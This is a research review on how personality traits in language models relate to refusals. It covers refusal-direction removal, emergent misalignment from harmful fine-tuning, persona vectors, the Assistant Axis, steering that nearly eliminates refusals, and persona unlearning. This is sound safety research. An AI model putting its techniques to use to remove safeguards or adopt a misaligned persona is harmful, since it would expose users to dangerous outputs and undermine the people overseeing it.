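Because every version had the same post-training, the surviving lead must come from the earlier stage. The values tested overlap with safety, which makes this a harder test than asking whether a sense of humour survives. Although the lead survived, the researchers acknowledge that the edit removed much of the benefit, so the trait did not remain intact. The models were too small to discuss dilemmas reliably in their own words, so the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to fixed answers.

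Even billions of tokens of comments did little to improve the models' values when added late in training, so the result gives no reason to expect small datasets to work. This is consistent with the view that lasting character needs exposure in many contexts, although here the timing mattered as well as the amount.

### Adding traits to models with weak or missing safety tuning

Another way to find out whether a trait depends on safety tuning is to add it to a model that has little. *Persona Cartography* (2026) trained adapters that raise or lower each of the Big Five traits in six models. In a further test, the researchers attached the adapters to mixtures of a base model and its instruction-tuned version. The weights of such a mixture are

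W = W_base + α(W_tuned − W_base) + BA,

where α is the fraction of post-training that remains and BA is the adapter. The adapters had learned their traits on the fully tuned model (α = 1), but they still worked when α was only 0.25. At lower values their effect weakened. The researchers could not tell whether the adapters themselves had stopped working or the models had become too much like base models to answer multiple-choice questions.

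An adapter can therefore preserve a trait even when most of the post-training beneath it is removed. This is evidence against the worry that a personality trait would collapse along with the underlying assistant. But a quarter of the post-training remained, and refusals may not weaken in proportion to α. The adapters also came from a version of Open Character Training, which uses far more text than a few hundred examples.

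The researchers also trained traits into a model that had read only text from before 1930 and had no concept of an AI assistant. They had to rewrite the trait descriptions in the language of the period. The model was less coherent than modern ones and did not acquire every trait, but some of the adapters clearly worked, so character training evidently doesn't always require a model that already knows what an AI assistant is.

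*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* made a more controlled comparison by varying the share of safety examples in post-training from none to 60%. Even with none, the models that had learned the character from the start did better than the rest on the constitution and dilemma measures. Adding safety examples made the models harder to misuse but had little effect on those two measures. In these models, values and refusals came largely from different parts of the training.

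A trait added after refusal removal may be easy to lose. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trained safe behaviour back into a model without refusals, using classifiers that read its activations. Fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations then raised the harmfulness scores of two versions from 0.09 to 0.83 and from 0.08 to 0.91, where 1 is the worst. Llama 3 8B with its original safety tuning stayed at 0.12 in the same test.

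The researchers suggest, but have not tested, that the later training overrode the small adapter that held the new behaviour. If so, any trait in a similar adapter could be at risk. But the edit had suppressed exactly the behaviour they were trying to restore, so a trait unrelated to refusal might last longer.

A model whose refusals have been removed can also regain some caution through prompting alone. *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (Chacón Menke and Tan, 2025) tested four such small models on 90 harmful requests. Each model answered, criticised its own answer for harm and then rewrote it, a method taken from constitutional AI, in which a model revises its answers according to written principles.

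| Model without refusals | Harmful first answers | Harmful revised answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 46.7% | 8.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.9% | 26.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0% | 18.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81.1% | 56.7% |

Qwen improved least because it often failed to identify its first answer as harmful. Kabir and Tiganj found the same contrast in separately edited copies of the two models. After refusal removal, Llama identified harmful requests better than Qwen and responded more strongly to a reminder about safety. This agreement makes the difference more likely to be real, but it could come from the models themselves or from how well the edit suits each one.

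The experiment shows that deleting the refusal direction can leave intact much of the judgement that a cautious character would need. It is not evidence of a lasting trait, because the instructions told the models to look for harm and to refuse politely if they found it, and the researchers did not train the models on their revised answers, as full constitutional AI would.

### Whether refusals and personality can be separated

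The helpful-only GPT-4o that Wang and colleagues studied had no refusal training but was not generally malicious, so a model can evidently have a decent personality without refusals. A model can also keep its refusals when its voice changes, since the original Bella had a new voice and still refused 98 of 100 requests. But personality and refusal also affect each other, and the clearest evidence comes from experiments that change personality and then count refusals.

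Cao (2026), in *Making Your LLMs More Objective*, gave three small models system prompts describing 15 roles and traits. They ranged from harmless roles and ordinary personality traits to characters meant to weaken safety. For each request x and trait τ, Cao recorded whether the model refused, r(x, τ), and compared this with its decision without a trait, r(x, none). The flip rate is

F = share of all pairs (x, τ) for which r(x, τ) ≠ r(x, none).

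A model's refusal rate can stay the same even when its decisions change, for example if a trait makes it refuse ten requests it used to accept and accept ten it used to refuse. The flip rate, the share of decisions that changed, was 12.4% on harmful requests and 11.4% on harmless ones in Llama 3.2 3B, 9.1% and 21.0% in Qwen3.5 4B, and 18.1% and 20.3% in Gemma 4 E2B. Harmless roles and ordinary traits changed decisions, as did hostile characters.

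Cao then trained the models so that their internal response to a request stayed close to what it was without a trait, along the few directions where traits had the most effect. The flip rates on harmful requests fell to between 4.0% and 5.7%, and general ability barely changed. A trait's influence on refusals is therefore partly avoidable. But the tests didn't measure how strongly the models still expressed their traits, so some of the improvement could come from weaker traits.

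Trained traits also affect refusals. In the Persona Cartography experiments, an adapter that lowered agreeableness made Llama 3.1 8B comply with more harmful requests. One that raised agreeableness made the model harder to trick but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. This seems to contradict Cheung and Yang, who found that training for warmth weakens safety. The explanation may be that "agreeableness" covers both going along with people, which favors complying with a dangerous request, and caring about their welfare, which favors refusing it. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* had also found that training models only on personality statements made them refuse more.

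A model's learned character may affect its answers even when it still seems to refuse harmful requests. The models in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* could give malicious answers when the wording of a request suited the character they had learned, and an ordinary refusal test might miss this.

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, identified one direction for a compliant persona and another for refusal in the activations of both Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The two directions were largely distinct, with a cosine of −0.28 in Qwen and −0.18 in Llama, where −1 would mean exact opposites. Yet steering towards the compliant persona cut refusals from 97.4% to 1.6% in Llama and from 69.0% to 31.9% in Qwen.

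Part of that fall reflects damage to the model, since 56% of the steered Llama's answers were incoherent or otherwise unusable. To test the cause, the researchers then removed the persona direction from the activations. Removing it at the layer where they had added it brought Llama's refusals back to 96.8%. Removing it at a later layer, which is a better test, brought refusals back to 85.9%, whereas removing a random direction there left them at 1.6%.

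Refusal and personality are therefore separate enough that one can remain without the other, but they are not independent. Traits unrelated to deciding whether to help, such as dry humour, are the most likely to survive refusal removal unchanged, while caution and compliance are the least likely. Personality could also affect refusal, since a strongly cautious character might still decline some requests in its own words after the usual refusals are gone.

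### An experiment that would settle it

A decisive test would train several instruction-tuned models from different families on three traits at increasing distances from refusal: caution, optimism and terseness. It would use sets of perhaps 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples, with the same number of weight updates for each size. A matching set of neutral examples, equal in length and format, would provide a comparison model for every trained one. Each pair of models would then go through the same treatments:

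1. no further change;
2. refusal removal;
3. a control edit of equal size along a random direction;
4. harmful fine-tuning;
5. harmless fine-tuning of the same length.

The neutral model matters because removal can shift a trait by itself. Let T be the trait score of the trained model and N that of its neutral partner, with 0 for before the treatment and 1 for after. The share of the trait that survives is

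S = (T₁ − N₁) / (T₀ − N₀).

As an invented example, suppose that optimism training raises a model's score from 50 to 70, and that after refusal removal the trained model scores 80 and the neutral one 62. The gap between them has shrunk from 20 points to 18, so S is 0.9. The edit has made both models more optimistic, but a tenth of the installed trait has gone. Someone who looked only at the trained model would wrongly conclude that the trait had grown. Fafuła's results show that this mistake is a realistic danger.

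People who don't know which model wrote an answer should rate its style, and choice tasks should measure the models' dispositions. Both should use ordinary requests that none of the models would refuse, with no system prompt to cue the character. Questionnaires could supplement these measures but not replace them, since some of the harmfully trained models that Weckauff and colleagues studied described themselves as well behaved. The researchers would also need to check that each removal of safety tuning had worked, that the models had kept their abilities, and that every version received the same prompts. They should repeat the whole procedure several times, because a single training run can produce an unusual character by chance.

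These treatments would test what the three views predict about refusal removal and harmful fine-tuning. If stable character takes extended training, traits should also survive better when the training examples are more varied, so at least one of the larger sets should have a narrow and a broad version. Equal fading after refusal removal and the random edit would mean the trait was fragile, and only greater fading after refusal removal would show that it depended on the refusals.

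## Where in the network personality is held

An edit that removes a model's refusals is more likely to damage a personality trait if the refusals and the trait depend on the same parts of the network. Researchers have looked for personality in a model's activations, weights, layers and individual components. They often conclude that a trait is "stored" or "encoded" in one of these places, but they use these words for several different findings.

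### Four senses of storage

The claim that part of a network stores a trait can mean that:

- researchers can read the trait there, because activity in that part differs when the model shows it;
- adding the signal produces the trait;
- removing the signal stops the trait;
- the signal does not return after removal.

Reading a signal is the weakest evidence, because a network can contain information that has no effect on what it writes. Adding a signal can produce a trait even if the model normally produces that trait in some other way. Removing a signal shows that the model relied on it, provided the removal didn't damage the model more generally. The fourth sense matters most for whether a trait lasts, since a network that rebuilds a deleted signal has not lost the trait.

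Most of these tests use projection, which measures how far an activation points along a chosen direction. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the method. Take a direction v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and an activation h = (3, 1). The projection is

h · v = 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6.

If an activation is (3, 1) and the direction for humour is v = (0.6, 0.8), the humour reading is their dot product, 2.6. Adding 2v changes the activation to (4.2, 2.6) and raises the reading to 4.6. Subtracting 2.6v from the original activation instead gives (1.44, −1.08), which has a reading of zero. Neither change affects the part of the activation at right angles to v. Refusal removal applies the same subtraction to the weights, so that the layers' outputs no longer have a component along the refusal direction.

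### Persona vectors

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated way to find a trait's direction. Given the trait's name and a short description, the system writes prompts that bring out the trait and prompts that bring out its opposite, then computes the direction from the model's answers. The researchers concentrated on evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up, and also tried politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. They used Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

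The vectors meet the first two senses of storage. The reading along a vector rises before the model starts its answer, so it predicts which persona the model will adopt. Adding the "evil" vector made the models talk about unethical acts, and adding the sycophancy vector made them flatter the user. The evidence on removal is less clear, because subtracting a vector from a model that had picked up a bad trait in training reduced the trait but also made the model less capable.

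Persona vectors can also predict what a training set will do before anyone trains on it. The researchers compare each answer in the set with the answer the model would have given by itself:

projection difference = average of [a(y) · v − a(y′) · v].

Here y is the answer in the training set, y′ is the model's own answer to the same prompt, and a is the average activation over an answer. If the training answers average 2.6 along the sycophancy direction and the model's own answers average 1.1, the difference is 1.5, and training should make the model more sycophantic. The model's own answers are subtracted because training on flattering examples changes a model little if it already flatters.

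To test this on ordinary data, the researchers sorted a large collection of real conversations by projection difference and trained models on high, low and random samples. The high samples strengthened the trait more than the random ones, and the low samples usually weakened it. This held even after another model filtered out the answers that openly showed the trait. Some of the remaining examples would be hard for a person to spot. For example, requests for romantic role-play activated the sycophancy vector, and answers to vague questions made the model more likely to make things up.

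Someone with a few hundred examples could use this method to check for unintended traits before training. The projection difference predicts the direction of a change, but the experiments did not test how long the change lasts.

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) followed these directions through the training of Olmo 3 7B. They found usable persona vectors within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and those early vectors could still steer the finished assistant. This supports the view that post-training works with characters the model already represents. However, the directions kept changing throughout pretraining, and different ways of eliciting a trait gave directions that could all steer the model but brought out different aspects of the trait. A researcher who deletes one direction may therefore leave others in place.

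### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* mapped 275 roles, such as consultant, gamer, oracle and ghost, in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each role had five prompts, and each model answered 240 questions under every prompt, for 1,200 answers per role. A judge model picked out the answers that were in character, and the researchers averaged the activations over those answers to get a vector for each role.

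The researchers then looked for the directions along which the roles differed most. Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation. The most important one was nearly the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. It ran from bards, ghosts and other fantastical figures at one end to evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The default Assistant was 0.03 from the end with the evaluators, on a scale where the most extreme roles are at 0 and 1. On the other main directions it was somewhere in the middle. They defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average of the role vectors.

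Steering along the axis changed who the models claimed to be. When a prompt told Qwen that it was a debugger and asked its name, it normally gave its real name and developer. When steered away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering in that direction often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Steering towards the Assistant made the models less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt told them to play a harmful character.

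The axis matters for installed traits because some popular ones lie far from the Assistant. In Llama, the most distant traits included sarcastic, irreverent and flippant, and in Qwen they included goofy and nonchalant. Training a model to be sarcastic may therefore weaken its Assistant persona as well as change its tone, which could affect safety. The further a prompted role lay from the Assistant, the more often the model tended to answer a harmful request in the next turn, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, and only the demons were especially harmful, so distance makes bad behaviour possible but does not cause it. These roles were also prompted, and prompted roles are an unreliable guide to trained ones.

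The researchers could stabilise the Assistant by setting a minimum reading, τ, along the axis v:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0).

If the reading is already above τ, nothing changes. In the two-number example, a minimum of 4 would add 1.4v to the activation, raising its reading from 2.6 to 4. With a suitable minimum, the method cut harmful answers to role-play attacks by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama without lowering their scores on ability tests. It was useful only when applied to several neighbouring layers at once (8 of Qwen's 64 and 16 of Llama's 80), which suggests that no single layer holds the Assistant's character.

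Two tests suggest that much of the axis comes from pretraining. In the first, the researchers fed the instruction-tuned Gemma's role-play answers to the base model and repeated the analysis. The main directions were nearly identical in the two models. This shows that the base model distinguishes the same characters when it reads their answers, but not that it uses those directions when it generates text.

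In the second, more informative test, the researchers took the axis from instruction-tuned models, added it to the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, and had them complete openings such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant end led to completions that mentioned therapists and consultants more often and people with a religious purpose less often. Completions describing the model's own character more often included words like "friendly" and "helpful". Post-training seems to have added further associations to this direction, including being an AI. The test covered only these two base models, and neither was the base of the Qwen model in the main study.

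### A persona core shared between subjects

The directions above come from models playing a character. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested whether fine-tuning on harmful advice depends on similar directions, and whether those directions return after being deleted. The study used one model, Qwen 2.5 14B, whose activations contain 5,120 numbers.

Nadaf had the original model write an answer under a neutral prompt. Nadaf then ran this answer through the model twice, once with a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with a prompt describing the same speaker as careful. Because the answer was identical, any difference in its activations had to come from how the model represented the speaker. For each of four subjects (medicine, finance, extreme sports and programming), Nadaf kept the four directions that captured most of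 this difference. Each set of four directions defines a subspace, and researchers can remove all four from an activation at once.

The four subspaces overlapped heavily, averaging 0.513 on a scale from 0 (entirely separate) to 1 (identical), compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces of the same size. Nadaf combined them into a shared core and built similar cores for differences in style and topic. The persona core overlapped the style core by only 0.182, which counts against the view that character is only a matter of style. The contrast was between reckless and careful speakers, though, so the finding concerns a disposition and does not apply directly to humour or terseness.

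Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on harmful advice while removing the persona subspace from its activations at every step. Without this removal, training on the same data led to misaligned answers to 27.7% of general questions. Removing the subspace brought the figure to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the subspace to the original model, which had no harmful training, produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers, while adding a random vector of equal strength produced none.

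This is strong evidence that the signal can cause the behaviour and that this kind of training depends on it. But the model also failed to learn the harmful advice it was being trained to give, and its score for that fell from 0.902 to zero. Nadaf therefore can't tell whether the intervention removed a tendency to misbehave or the ability to represent a bad character at all. The two results also aren't independent, because both scores come from the same rating of how aligned an answer is.

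The same removal worked much less well after the harmful training. Taking the subspace out of the activations while the model wrote its answers eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. The rest may reach the answers by other routes.

Editing the weights after training did not work at all. Nadaf tried three edits:

1. One attempted to separate a general tendency to misbehave from the ability to portray a bad adviser, and delete only the tendency. It weakened the portrayal more than the tendency.
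2. Another subtracted the persona component from the weight changes that the harmful training had made. This component was only 0.3% of the total change, and removing it did not reduce misalignment.
3. The last deleted the persona directions from the matrices through which layers write their output. Nadaf then injected the persona signal to see how much would bring the misbehaviour back. It took no more than in the unedited model.

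After the third edit, Nadaf extracted the persona directions again and found about 97% of the signal inside the subspace the edit was supposed to clear. The network had not been trained further, so it must have produced the signal from its remaining weights, and the subspace clearly failed the fourth test of storage.

The failure covers a fairly narrow case, because all three edits translated the directions from activations into weights in the same simple way. The resulting weight directions had almost no overlap with the weight changes that cause misalignment. Nadaf identified a more promising set of weight directions but did not try editing them after training. Nadaf also tested the weight edits only by measuring the probabilities the model gave to prepared answers, without having a judge rate free text. And since Nadaf extracted the subspace from an instruction-tuned model, the study does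 not show whether the subspace came from pretraining or post-training.

Deleting a single direction from the weights works well for removing refusals. If a persona is harder to remove this way, even with an edit that targets it, then an edit that targets only refusals is unlikely to remove the persona by accident. That edit could still weaken the persona or change how it shows.

### Transplants and the method of training

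Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, found a persona direction in one Qwen 2.5 32B model and added it to a second that shared only its pretraining and had not been trained on the harmful examples. About 2.8% of the second model's answers were then misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. The effect was small but appeared across all eight test questions.

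A second model was necessary because the base model could not express the persona. A classifier could detect the persona's direction in the base model's activations quite accurately, but steering along it mostly made the text incoherent. A model can therefore represent a persona before it can express it, which might also explain why the Persona Cartography adapters weakened when less than a quarter of the post-training remained.

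Removing a direction gave a clearer result. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing the persona direction from that training cut misaligned answers from about 21% to 10%. Removing a random direction, or the persona direction found in models trained on insecure code, had no effect. Drake and Eberstadt compared the directions from four kinds of harmful training. The closest pair had a cosine similarity of 0.27, and the other five pairs were between 0.03 and 0.12. Repeated training on the same insecure code gave directions with cosine similarities of 0.75 to 0.84, so chance variation between runs does not explain the differences between kinds of training.

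This seems to conflict with the large shared core that Nadaf found, perhaps partly because the studies measured overlap differently. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, which makes unrelated directions look similar. When Drake and Eberstadt corrected for this, the cosine between the finance and sports directions fell from 0.57 to 0.04. Nadaf compared the subspaces with random ones, which does not correct for it. But a general distortion should also have made Nadaf's persona core resemble the style and topic cores, and it mostly did not. Most likely, the effects of different kinds of training share a component of uncertain size, but a good deal of each effect is specific to the kind of training.

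The training method also affects whether a model draws on an existing persona. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen 2.5 32B on the same insecure code with adapters of different ranks and with full fine-tuning. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 10.4% at rank one to 1.3% at rank 64, and was about 0.3% with full fine-tuning. The rank-one adapter moved the activations towards the persona direction (a cosine of +0.17), while full fine-tuning moved them slightly away (−0.10).

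Their explanation is that a small adapter, unlike full fine-tuning, has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so it is easier to amplify a character who might write such code. If this holds for harmless traits, a small adapter may be more likely than full fine-tuning to instill a whole character along with the habit it teaches. That is far from certain, because the effect did not appear in the 7B and 14B models, and bad medical advice made about 22% of answers misaligned even with full fine-tuning.

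Experiments that steer a model during training seem to contradict each other. Drake and Eberstadt steered a 7B model away from the persona direction while training it on bad medical advice, and misalignment rose from 24% to 50%. Anthropic's researchers steered models towards a bad trait and found that this prevented the models from acquiring it.

Compensation for the steering during training would explain both results. Suppose that fitting the examples requires a value of 3 along the persona direction (the numbers are invented). If researchers subtract 2 throughout training, the weights must learn to supply 5, and that 5 remains when the steering stops. If they add 2 instead, the weights need to supply only 1. Nadaf's method set the value to zero whatever the weights supplied, so compensating would not have helped the model fit the examples.

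### How small a weight change can be

The adapters in the Persona Cartography experiments originally had rank 64. The researchers reduced the rank to see how simple the change could be, and the traits remained strong even at rank one. A rank-one change to a weight matrix is a column of numbers b multiplied by a row of numbers a. For an input x, it adds

b (a · x)

to the matrix's output. It measures how far the input points along one direction, a, and writes a proportional amount along another, b. This is close to steering, except that the strength depends on the input.

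In a model of width 5,120, a and b have 10,240 numbers in total. A full square matrix of that width has about 26.2 million, roughly 2,560 times as many. An adapter usually changes many matrices, so the whole trait takes more than 10,240 numbers, but the change to each matrix can be very simple. The adapter also doesn't have to contain the whole trait. For extraversion, the original model already has the words and social knowledge of an outgoing person, so the adapter only has to make the model use them.

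With two of these adapters attached, the matrix becomes

W + s₁B₁A₁ + s₂B₂A₂,

where s₁ and s₂ set the strength of each trait. When the researchers combined an adapter that lowers conscientiousness with one that raises extraversion, Llama 3.1 8B scored about the same on each trait as it did with the matching adapter alone. A negative strength reversed a trait. Gemma 3 27B tends to grow desperate when it faces a puzzle with no solution, and an adapter for high neuroticism calmed it when the researchers multiplied the adapter by −1.

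*PERSONA* (2026) uses the same arithmetic on activations. It multiplies trait directions to set their strength, adds them to combine traits, and subtracts them to suppress traits. The arithmetic works in both places, which suggests that many traits are roughly additive, at least at moderate strengths.

Side effects limit the usefulness of this arithmetic. Each adapter also changed traits it did not target, and when the researchers combined five adapters in Llama, the model's general knowledge tended to decline once their total strength passed about two. An adapter's effects also come partly from the training method, not only from the trait it targets. A control adapter, trained to keep all five traits unchanged, altered how often Llama apologised for mistakes it had not made almost as much as the adapter for high agreeableness did.

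Traits in the weights had one clear advantage over prompts. Over 15 turns of conversation, a prompt asking Llama to be less open to new ideas gradually lost its effect, while the adapter for low openness stayed about as strong as it was at the start.

### Layers and attention heads

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer usually contains attention heads, which carry information from one part of the text to another, and a feed-forward block, which transforms the information at each position. Researchers disagree about where in this stack personality is stored, partly because they use "stored" in different senses.

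Even studies that only read traits can differ on where they appear. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) found that information about the Big Five becomes readable in the early layers and stays readable through the later ones. *DPN-LE* (2026) plotted activations from the 28-layer Qwen 2.5 7B and found that high and low levels of a trait separated clearly only from layer 14 onwards. These findings are compatible because a classifier can pick up a faint signal, whereas a plot of the main variation shows a trait only once it is one of the largest differences. *Psychological Concept Neurons* also found that the neurons most specific to one trait were mainly in the middle layers. Changing these neurons shifted the trait readings, but what the model wrote also depended on other mechanisms.

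*Steering at the Source* (2026) narrowed the search to individual attention heads. For each head, the researchers calculated how much of its output pointed along the persona direction. Three heads in layer 20 of Qwen 2.5 7B stood out, as did three in layer 14 of Llama 3.1 8B. Steering these heads raised the trait scores, although the most effective head varied by trait. Steering a few heads is therefore enough to strengthen a trait, but this doesn't show that the trait depends on them.

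An informal experiment on a similar Qwen model shows how much the sense of storage matters. An independent researcher took a version trained on bad medical advice and searched for the smallest set of components that would repair it. The method was to run the original model on the same question and copy the activations of selected components into the bad model. The search settled on 17 attention heads in layers 12 to 19. A judge model then rated answers to 36 new medical questions without knowing which version had written them:

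| Version | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Trained on bad advice | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| With 17 heads copied from the original | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| With three safe example answers in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| With one direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| With an instruction to be safe | 10 | 3 | 23 |

Copying 17 heads worked much better than removing one direction, so the bad advice did not depend on a single direction. The components that fine-tuning changed most were not the ones that mattered most for the repair. The researcher suspects that training rearranged existing mechanisms rather than building new ones.

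Adding the direction to the original model was much less effective. It eliminated the model's preference for safe answers on a multiple-choice measure, where the score fell from 25.1 to −0.2. But when the model wrote its own answers to 15 questions, 9 were still safe, compared with 14 before the change and 12 after adding a random direction. Nadaf's successful injection used several directions in a larger model, which may explain the difference. This informal result comes from one training run and very few questions, but it is a good reason to distrust studies that measure a trait only through multiple-choice answers.

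The same researcher also found that classifiers detected sycophancy, agreeableness and risk-seeking best at layers 20 and 21. To find out which layers the traits depended on, the researcher damaged one component at a time and compared how much the trait weakened with how much the model's score on a science test fell. For sycophancy, the largest differences were mostly in the attention heads of layers 12 to 16 and the feed-forward blocks of layers 14 and 18. The trait therefore seems to be largely determined before the layers where it is easiest to detect.

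Disabling 12 of the most important components lowered sycophantic choices from 97% to 78% and barely affected the other traits or the science score. No single component had much effect, so the trait seems to depend on many weak contributors, most of which the search did not find. In a separate test, disabling 17 components linked to sycophancy, agreeableness and conscientiousness raised choices typical of psychopathy from 9% to 35%. The polite assistant character may therefore help suppress darker traits. Both results come from two-choice questions in one model.

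The choice of which layers to train can also affect how far a trait spreads. Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice, changing only three neighbouring layers at a time. They measured how steeply unsafe behaviour on other subjects rose as it became more common on the training subject. The rise was steeper after training the first three layers than after training the last three in all ten pairs of subjects. With medical training and questions about home repairs, for example, the slope was 0.63 for the first three layers and 0.37 for the last three. Someone who wants a trait to stay on one subject could therefore train only the late layers, while training the early layers should suit a trait meant to appear everywhere.

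That advice may not apply to every trait. Sycophancy spread almost completely to new subjects whichever layers the researchers trained. Depth also affected steering differently from training, so the best layers for steering a trait may not be the best for training it. Steering produced the most unsafe answers at the middle layers, and how far the behaviour spread showed no steady trend with depth.

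Mukherjee and colleagues also found that adapters and full fine-tuning gave similar slopes, which differed by at most 0.13 in Qwen 2.5 14B. This limits the importance of the sharp difference that Drake and Eberstadt found between the two methods. That difference came from training on insecure code, in which the harm is hidden, while Mukherjee and colleagues used openly unsafe advice.

### Making a model forget a persona

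Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Persona Unlearning*, tried to change a model's weights so that it could no longer adopt a given persona, even when prompted to. They built a test covering six models and five personas: sycophantic, hallucinating, impolite, apathetic and evil. A forgetting score of 100 means the judge detected no sign of the persona, and 0 means the persona dominated the answers.

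Standard methods for making models forget facts often failed to remove personality traits. They can make a model less likely to repeat particular rude answers without stopping it from writing new ones. In an early test, one method made Llama 3.1 8B much worse at reproducing its original impolite answers, but the forgetting score rose only from 5.3 to 8.5. Two other methods scored about 74 and 75, but the judge could assess only 19 of 250 answers from one model and 3 from the other because the rest were nonsense.

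The researchers' own method, PACE, trains the model on 400 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair respond to the same question, one with the unwanted persona and one with a desirable alternative. PACE first uses the pairs to find a persona direction. It then trains the weights to reduce

max(0, s_target − s_counterpart + m),

where s_target is the reading along the persona direction when a prompt asks for the unwanted persona, s_counterpart is the original model's reading when a prompt asks for the alternative, and m is a safety margin. A second term keeps the rest of the activation close to that of the alternative, so that the model still has a sensible way to answer.

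PACE raised Llama's forgetting score for impoliteness from 3.7 to 100 and improved the quality of its answers, but Llama's average score on general tests fell from 68.7 to 63.8. In all 12 pairings of three smaller models with four personas, PACE caused more forgetting than any other method.

The second term was essential. In one comparison on sycophancy in Gemma 4 12B, the full method scored 59.2, lowering the persona reading alone scored 18.3, and using only the second term scored 14.9. This suggests that the persona does not lie entirely along that one direction, because if it did, lowering the reading should have been enough.

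PACE succeeded where Nadaf's weight edits had failed, perhaps because PACE trains the weights until the reading falls, whereas Nadaf used the directions to calculate which weights to change. This is only a possible explanation, because the studies used different models and personas.

Prompting could still elicit some of the suppressed personas. When another model rewrote the prompts up to five times to draw out the persona, Llama's forgetting score fell from 99.5 to 75.5 for sycophancy and from 90.5 to 70.5 for hallucination, but stayed at 100 for impoliteness. The suppression also held over five turns of conversation and, for impoliteness, in four other languages. All these tests changed the prompts, not the edited weights, so they show that a persona can become hard to elicit by prompting, but not that it would stay suppressed after further fine-tuning.
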